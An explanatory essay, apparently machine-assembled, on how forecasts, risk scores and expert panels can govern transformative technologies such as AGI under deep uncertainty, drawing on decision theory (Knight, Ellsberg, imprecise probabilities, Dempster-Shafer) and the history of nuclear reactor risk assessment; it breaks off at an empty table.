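# Prediction, risk metrics and expert consensus as ways to govern transformative technology under deep uncertainty

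## What is deep uncertainty, and which tools are meant to manage it?

Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions will lead to outcomes, how probable each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. Policy analysts use the term for problems such as climate change and planning infrastructure that has to last for generations. It also fits transformative technologies, whose effects on society could rival those of electricity, industrialisation or agriculture. The main current candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Governments and companies mostly try to govern such technologies with forecasts, risk metrics and expert consensus. Critics in the philosophy of risk and in forecasting research doubt that these tools work for technologies with no track record.

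Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The United States already has a similar arrangement. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a framework through which developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that within a few weeks the government had used this system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

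The imagined regulator has three documents. The first is a forecast that gives the model a 3% chance of contributing, within a year, to a cyberattack costing $1 billion. The second is a risk score, which in its full form multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results. This attack would add 0.03 × $1 billion, or $30 million, to the score. If nobody has the probabilities, the score may be only a grade on a test of what the model can do. The third is a statement from a panel of twelve security experts, ten of whom consider the release acceptable.

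A forecast is meant to give the probability of an event, which requires defining the event precisely enough to check later whether it happened. A risk score is meant to make different dangers comparable, which requires listing them and finding a common scale. An expert panel is meant to provide judgement where there are no data, but its agreement is useful only if the experts agree because of the evidence. How far these conditions hold depends on the kind of uncertainty the regulator faces.

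### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is so unusual that there is no group to put it in. "Knightian uncertainty" now refers to situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them.

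Car insurance shows why the difference between risk and uncertainty matters. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 5% chance of making a claim in a given year. Nobody can tell which drivers will crash, but the insurer can expect about 5,000 claims, with a standard deviation of only about 69 if the crashes are independent. The total is predictable enough for the insurer to treat claims as a regular cost. Knight argued that because a business can turn measurable risk into a cost of this kind, profit has to come from uncertainty that nobody can measure.

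Knight separated three sources of probability. People can work out some probabilities from first principles, as with a fair die. They can find others only by counting, as fire insurers do with burnt buildings. He called the rest estimates, and his example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will form an opinion of the chances and of how reliable that opinion is, but there are too few similar cases to check either. Releasing an AI model that can do things no earlier model could do looks much more like the manufacturer's decision than like insuring buildings against fire.

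Knight thought risk shaded into uncertainty by degrees, from a well-sorted group of insured buildings to a unique judgement. He conceded that a person facing one isolated decision will treat a measured probability and an estimate in the same way, because there are no other cases to pool it with. That concession gives some support to people who would put a probability on everything. Others prefer to represent weak knowledge with a range of probabilities, or with no probability at all.

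Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages and disadvantages. The regulator's 3% may be the best estimate anyone can make, but people can mistake it for such a calculation because it looks exactly like an insurer's number.

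Uncertainty can also be classified by whether it comes from randomness (aleatory uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Knight illustrated the difference with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts the chance of drawing red at 75%. Another knows only that both colours are present, so if he has to bet, he must treat the chances as even. Studying the urn could improve the second man's odds but not the first's, because the first man's only remaining uncertainty is the randomness of the draw. A regulator has the same reason to ask whether a 50% estimate reflects missing knowledge. If it does, more testing may change the estimate substantially, and the benefits of delay could outweigh its drawbacks.

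### Deep uncertainty and ignorance

Knightian uncertainty leaves a good deal in place. Everyone still agrees on what might happen and on which outcomes would be bad. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, gave the working definition of deep uncertainty that much of the later literature uses. It applies where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of these:

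- the conceptual model of how the main forces at work will shape the future
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model
- the value of the alternative outcomes.

A regulator can face all three kinds of disagreement at once. Experts may disagree about how the world works, such as whether a model that finds software flaws helps attackers more than defenders. Even if they agree on that, their estimates of the probability of a disaster may differ a hundredfold. And if they agree on both, they may still disagree about how much medical progress is worth delaying to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Better forecasting can help with the first two disagreements but not the third.

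Lempert and colleagues concluded that a policy tuned to a best guess about the future may fail if events turn out differently. They recommended looking for robust policies, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures.

Assessors at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sometimes cannot quantify an uncertainty, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* gives two reasons. They may understand the question but be unable to judge how large the uncertainty is, or the question may have no clear meaning, so that nobody could attach a probability to the answer. For example, "Is this model safe?" has no clear meaning until someone specifies for whom, in whose hands and compared with what.

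Ignorance goes further still, because some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, includes it among four conditions in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). He distinguishes them by how confident people are in their knowledge of the probabilities and in their knowledge of the outcomes. The table gives an example of each condition.

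| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk: car insurance | Ambiguity: disputed harms of genetically modified crops |
| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty: a flood under climate change | Ignorance: the ozone hole before anyone had thought of it |

The flood belongs under uncertainty because engineers know what a flood is but can't be sure how likely one is. They have long records of river levels, but a warming climate changes the process that produced those records. A town that builds its wall for a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of seeing such a flood at least once in thirty years. If the true yearly chance has risen to 3%, the thirty-year chance is 60%, and engineers can't tell from the old measurements alone which is right.

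Ambiguity is the least familiar of the four. Stirling argues that much of the quarrel over genetically modified crops was about what counts as harm, not about the likelihood of some agreed harm. People disagreed over whether harm meant damage to health, ecosystems, rural livelihoods or indigenous food cultures, or a few companies' control of the seed supply. Even if botanists could state exactly how often a modified gene would spread to wild plants, some people would call the spread an injury to nature and others a curiosity, and they could go on disagreeing long after it had happened.

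The ozone case shows that ignorance of a hazard can look like safety. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many spray cans, seemed inert and harmless. US aerosol production rose from 4.5 million cans in 1947 to 2.3 billion in 1968, according to a magazine report cited in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge* (Hadly, 2018). A careful risk assessment in 1960 could have scored the cans well on flammability and toxicity. Chemists first proposed in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. The problem then moved to another cell of the table, because scientists could now name the outcome and argue about its probability.

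Ignorance is hard to plan for because nobody can give a current example of it. *Out of sight but still in mind* proposes that risk assessments include separate entries for relevant knowledge that is missing and for how knowledge may change over time. These entries would make the gaps visible, though they help most with gaps that somebody already suspects.

Stirling insists that his table sorts problems by how people regard their own knowledge, not by the problems' objective nature. People may be wrong about how much they know, or may disagree about it. A developer can sincerely treat as risk what a critic treats as ignorance, so a good part of the argument over AI is about which cell of the table it belongs in.

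### How to grade a probability

Forecasting researchers answer the complaint that probabilities for unusual events are mere opinion by pointing out that opinions can be more or less accurate, and that their accuracy can be measured.

The simplest check on forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

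A scoring rule is a formula that grades each forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives 30% for rain averages 0.21, while perfect foresight would score 0. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honest reporting gives the best expected score.

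The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, also rewards honesty but penalizes surprises much more heavily. Suppose two forecasters gave a disaster probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores (in natural logarithms, where closer to zero is better) are −4.6 and −9.2. For tail risks, meaning rare events with very large consequences, the choice of rule therefore determines whether a forecaster is noticeably penalized for giving a probability a hundred times lower.

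A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. If 4 of 200 earlier model releases led to a serious incident, the starting estimate for the next release is 2%. But the regulator could instead count only the 20 most capable models, and if 3 of those led to an incident, the estimate is 15%. Knight repeated a statistician's warning about choosing the wrong class. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population at home, but this did not make the Philippines a healthy place, because the general population includes the very old and the sick. Knight also observed that people can always form a class if they accept a loose enough idea of similarity. A technology without close precedents may have several loose classes to choose from, and the choice can matter more than any later refinement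 of the estimate.

### The problem of timing

Waiting would improve all three of the regulator's documents, because more incidents would fill out the reference class and the experts would have more to agree about. The British philosopher David Collingridge described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

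Stirling's work on "lock-in" supports the second half of the dilemma. He lists the QWERTY keyboard, narrow-gauge railways and the light-water nuclear reactor as choices that crowded out their alternatives and then became hard to reverse. Even the use of aerosol cans, which might seem easier to give up than a railway network, had grown for more than two decades before anyone raised the alarm.

AI policymakers now face the same problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". The nations that attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in Britain, mandated the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the technology advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments can act early on thin evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait and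 intervene too late.

The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling suggests asking how reversible the effects of any technological path are and how easily the industry around it could later change direction. It is often easier to answer these questions than to predict what the technology will do.

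### Adequate for what?

Forecasts, risk scores and expert panels can be adequate in different senses. A tool may be accurate enough, good enough for choosing between policies, or fit to justify a decision in public, without being adequate in the other senses.

A forecast's usefulness for a decision depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose a regulator will refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster. If forecasters' estimates run from 5% to 40%, most of them must be badly wrong, but they all lead to a refusal. If the estimates run from 0.5% to 2%, the forecasters are much closer together, but the regulator still can't decide because the estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

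Stirling's best evidence on this point comes from energy policy, a field with decades of practice in measuring risk. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister could have cited any one of them as a "science-based" justification, even though the full set gave almost no help in choosing a power station. By contrast, the UK's 2003 scientific review of genetically modified crops openly set out gaps and disagreements, and observers described the result as "neither a red nor a green light".

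The American arrangement for testing AI models clearly raises the question of public justification. The White House finalised its framework in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The classified test may well measure cyber capabilities accurately, and officials may find it decisive, but people outside the government cannot judge either.

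## Does rational choice require a probability for everything?

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and many think a rational person has one for every event that bears on a decision, even an event with no reference class. On this view, the regulator's 3% doesn't have to be based on records like an insurer's, but it does have to be consistent with the regulator's other beliefs and choices. Critics reply that when there is very little evidence, a single number is more precise than the evidence justifies, and a range can be just as rational.

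### The Bayesian case

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be drawn into bets that lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti built a full argument on this idea in *La prévision* (1937). He measured a person's degree of belief in an event by the price they consider fair for a bet on it. If they consider *qS* a fair price for a bet that pays *S* when the event happens, their degree of belief is *q*.

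Suppose an official considers 0.4 a fair price for a bet that an AI model will cause a serious incident this year and 0.7 a fair price for a bet that it won't. With stakes of $100, a bookmaker can sell the official both bets for $40 + $70 = $110. Exactly one will pay $100, so the official loses $10 either way. If the prices were 0.2 and 0.7, the bookmaker would buy both bets from the official for $90 and collect $100. In general, buying both bets at prices *q* and *r* with stake *S* yields a net *S*(1 − *q* − *r*), so the official avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

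A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each law of probability, how to construct a Dutch book against someone whose betting prices break that law. It also gives the converse theorem that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this theorem independently in 1955.

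The official could refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that inconsistent prices guarantee the official a gain if the bookmaker takes the wrong side of the bets. He calls this a "Czech book". He repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

Two other limits matter more for AI. First, avoiding a Dutch book requires consistent probabilities, not accurate ones, so an official who gives an incident a 1% chance and a colleague who gives it 60% are equally safe. Second, the argument assumes that everyone has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Suppose the official would pay at most $20 for a bet that pays $100 if an incident occurs, and would sell it for no less than $40. These limits are equivalent to paying at most $60 for the opposite bet and selling it for no less than $80. The two bets together always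 pay $100, and the official would pay at most $80 for the pair and sell it for no less than $120. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from those prices, so a person with a range of probabilities can avoid Dutch books too.

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead of prices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he set out seven postulates about preferences between actions. If a person's preferences satisfy all seven, they can be represented by a set of probabilities and a numerical scale of how much the person values each outcome (utility). The person always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences in this way.

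One postulate requires a person to rank any two actions, or to be indifferent between them. Another, central to what Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two plans for releasing a model differ only in what happens if criminals steal it, the regulator should be able to choose between them without considering what happens if it isn't stolen. Savage offered the postulates as maxims that people would want to follow once they had thought about them.

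The practical argument for the Bayesian view is that the regulator must either approve the release or refuse it. Suppose releasing the model would bring $50 million of benefits, and the attack it might contribute to would cost $1 billion. Release then has a positive expected value only if the attack's probability is below 5%. A regulator who approves the release is acting as if the probability is below 5%, and one who refuses is acting as if it is higher. Bayesians think it is better to state the number so that others can criticise it.

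Numbers can also be clearer than words, even for unique events. In early February 2022 Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before Russia invaded. Readers could see how likely the forecasters thought an invasion was and how fast their estimate was rising.

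But a choice implies only a limit on the regulator's probability, not an exact figure. A regulator who approves the release might put the chance of an attack at 4.9% or at 0.0001%. Even the limit holds only if the regulator is maximising expected value. A regulator might put the chance at 2% and still refuse, because they don't trust that estimate.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage came from the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whose paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) argued that many reasonable people knowingly reject Savage's postulates in some situations. His most famous example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet on its color pays $100.

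| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to black means *r* > *b*, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair and so should not affect which bet people prefer.

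Ellsberg tried his examples on leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed Savage's postulates. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke them and kept to his choices.

Raiffa then replied by comparing two plans that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Under plan A, heads means betting on red and tails means betting on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads means betting on black and tails means betting on "red or yellow". People with Ellsberg's preferences like plan A's bet better however the coin lands, so it seems they should prefer plan A. But whichever colour comes out of the urn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both have a 50% chance of winning and there is no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes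 the problem. The coin does remove the unknown odds that people were avoiding, but his answer means giving up the natural idea that someone who prefers each part of a plan should prefer the whole.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation of the choices, from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. They think people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet probably knows something the other person doesn't. That suspicion would be mistaken with an honest urn but sensible if a company were choosing which of its safety tests to publish.

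### Working with a set of probabilities

People who think Ellsberg's choices are rational often replace the single probability function with a set of them, known as an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. For the urn, every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3.

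A set of probabilities can show how much evidence lies behind a belief, which a single probability of 50% cannot. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the set of probabilities for heads can contain only 0.5, whereas for an untested coin that may be biased it can contain every value from 0 to 1.

Ranges also appear when people know the probability of each part of a problem but not how the parts are connected. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. If the same tricks always defeat both, they fail together 10% of the time, and if one always works when the other fails, they never fail together. The two failure rates therefore give only a range of 0 to 10%, and a single number would require an assumption about how the safeguards are related.

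Someone who uses a set of probabilities needs a rule for making decisions with it. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility. The decision-maker finds each action's lowest expected utility across the set, then chooses the action for which this figure is highest. In the urn example, the rule favours betting on red over black ($33 against $0) and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" ($67 against $33), as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

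Leonid Hurwicz's alpha rule is less pessimistic. It gives a weight of α to an action's highest expected utility and 1 − α to its lowest. At α = 0.25, betting on black is worth about $17 and betting on "red or yellow" is worth $50, so the majority's choices still have the higher values. This holds for any α below one half. Above one half, the rule fits the minority who preferred the unknown odds. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each action with the one that would have turned out best.

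Suppose the regulator thinks the probability of the billion-dollar attack is somewhere from 1% to 10%. The expected value of release then ranges from a gain of $40 million to a loss of $50 million, compared with zero for refusal. The regulator would refuse under maximin, but would release under the alpha rule if α is above about 0.56. If the range were 6% to 10%, it would refuse under both rules.

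The difficulty is deciding where the range ends. Under maximin, adding one very pessimistic expert to the committee can reverse the decision, however little anyone else trusts that expert. Ellsberg's own rule reduces this effect by combining the worst case with a best estimate, which gets more weight the more confident the decision-maker is in it. But the critics of precise probabilities doubted that anyone had a best estimate.

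### Can people with imprecise probabilities learn and choose?

Bayesians reply that a precise probability can reflect how much evidence supports it, because a new observation changes it less when there is already more evidence. If all biases of the unknown coin seem equally likely at first, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. For a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another head raises it only to about 50.5%. The sizes of these changes reflect the difference in evidence, but they don't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin.

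Critics also argue that imprecise probabilities can make people refuse useful information. An example from the philosopher Roger White can be adapted to AI. Suppose an observer has no idea whether a model is safe. Someone who knows paints over the markings on a fair coin, writes the true answer, "safe" or "dangerous", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, and tosses it. Before looking, the observer gives heads a probability of 50%. If the word facing up is "safe", the coin has landed heads if and only if the model is safe. The probability of heads must now equal the probability that the model is safe, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the word is "dangerous". Looking at the coin has turned a precise 50% into complete ignorance, an effect called dilation.

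Suppose the observer can also pay $40 for a bet that wins $100 on heads. Before the observer looks, the bet has an expected profit of $10. After looking, an observer who follows maximin will turn it down, because its worst expected value is now a loss of $40. An observer who foresees this would pay up to $10 not to look. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for a precise Bayesian, who would therefore never pay to avoid it.

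Defenders of imprecise probability reply that every member of the committee has learned correctly from the coin, and that the members disagree about heads because they already disagreed about the model. Something similar could happen with a real safety test if experts disagreed about what its result meant. But a rule for cautious regulators still has a serious flaw if it gives them a reason to avoid a free test.

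Complete ignorance causes a worse problem, because it prevents learning from tests. Suppose a certain test result is nine times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. A person who thought danger 10% likely should move to 50%. But someone whose probabilities range from 0 to 100% will keep that range however many such results they see, because 0 stays at 0, 100% stays at 100%, and the values in between still fill the gap. A range of 1% to 50%, by contrast, moves to about 8% to 90% after one such result and 45% to 99% after two. Regulators who want to learn from tests therefore have to rule out the extremes before they start.

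Critics' final objection is that people with imprecise probabilities cannot choose sensibly. If the ranges of expected value for two actions overlap, some of the probabilities under consideration may favor one action and some the other. Defenders think this correctly reflects evidence that doesn't show which option is better, but the regulator still has to approve or refuse the release.

The philosopher Adam Elga added a problem about sequences of choices. Suppose someone is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone who follows maximin and considers each bet separately will refuse both, because either might have an expected loss of $10, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga claimed that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he later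 accepted that some can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. A regulator can avoid this problem by considering related decisions together, as long as it knows in advance which decisions are coming.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a related approach to AI. Lohn would have experts report belief and plausibility as well as "P(doom)", which is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't.

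The mathematics comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, any Dempster-Shafer belief function gives the lowest probabilities in some set of probability functions, so the method is closely related to imprecise probability. Lohn warns, however, that combining conflicting evidence can produce belief and plausibility values that are not limits on a probability.

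Lohn illustrates the method with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Only one face certainly has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Four faces could have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who wants a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three observed faces has a star.

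For AI, Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and he calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell the opinion [0.25, 0.75, 0] from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because both give that probability. The first expert has no ignorance left, so belief and plausibility are both 25%. The second has almost no evidence either way, so belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

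Lohn also suggests that some disagreements about AI may be partly about ignorance. In one study, sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] produce those two probabilities with the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. If the groups held these triplets, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different levels of belief.

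To show how to combine opinions, he imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying these gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and its plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

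The results change again if the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, or treats everything except their confidence in catastrophe as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
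| Everything else is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

All these results assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17% when there is no ignorance. Different rules can give such different and sometimes strange results, which he calls an important shortcoming.

Two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% for a catastrophe can support a combined probability of 4% or 81%, depending on where the experts began. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and independently found evidence against a catastrophe. If both instead started at 1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, one expert's evidence multiplied the odds by about 17 and the other's by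 about 25. Applying both to the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of about 81%.

Lohn's formula for turning a triplet into a probability has a similar weakness. It ignores *I*, so in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] the 0.4% that reflects evidence determines the whole answer. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe would raise the probability from 25% to 40%. If the analyst instead splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. A good part of the 25% therefore comes from the conversion rule rather than from what the expert knows.

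Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts might be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, because they have had less practice. His main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the formulas, is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

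## How well has risk assessment served earlier new technologies?

Engineers and scientists had to judge the chances of unprecedented disasters long before anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nuclear engineers developed the most elaborate method, and researchers can now compare its results with decades of accident records. NASA's managers and engineers gave very different odds of losing a Space Shuttle. The biologists who first recombined DNA did not use odds. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider raised the question of how far to trust a tiny probability.

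### Nuclear power

In 1957 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. In 1966 General Electric calculated a probability of one in a million. Raju (2014) explains in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the company assumed a catastrophe required three subsystems to fail, gave each a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and multiplied the three probabilities.

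In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a much more thorough calculation, the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. American reactors of the type it covered had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel. That record was too short to show that meltdowns were rare, because even if a core melted once every 100 years of operation on average, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no melts in 200. The team therefore calculated how often cores would melt from the failure rates of the reactors' parts.

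It used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works or fails. Some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safety system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. Both pumps need the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000, the whole system fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. A third pump would hardly change this, but a second, independent power supply would cut the risk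 by about 90%. The power supply would still be the better addition if pipes broke ten times as often, which would make the estimated risk of a melt ten times too low.

For real plants, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt somewhere in the country each year. The team expected most melts to kill nobody, and thought an accident at one of the 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. It said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and thought it probably hadn't overlooked any accident that would change the overall risk much.

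Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed an outside group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were "greatly understated". There were too few data on many parts, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several systems at once. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed, and they pointed out that nobody can list every possible sequence of failures. But the study also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made its estimate too pessimistic in that respect.

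Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They complained that the agency's research and regulation did not reflect WASH-1400's finding that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error were important risks. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

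On January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) accepted the review. It withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had understated the uncertainties, and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. It still let its staff use the study's method to compare accident sequences or designs.

Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. John Kemeny, who chaired the President's Commission on the accident, recalled how minor the first fault was in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks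 and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

WASH-1400 had warned about both small leaks and operator error. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), credits the Three Mile Island accident with restoring the method's reputation. But a regulator who had read only the headline figure, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year, would not have learned that a stuck valve could lead to such an accident.

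### Estimated and observed meltdowns

The table compares several calculated frequencies with the accident record. The worldwide record comes from Raju and runs to the end of 2012. The American figures come from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff.

| Basis | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|
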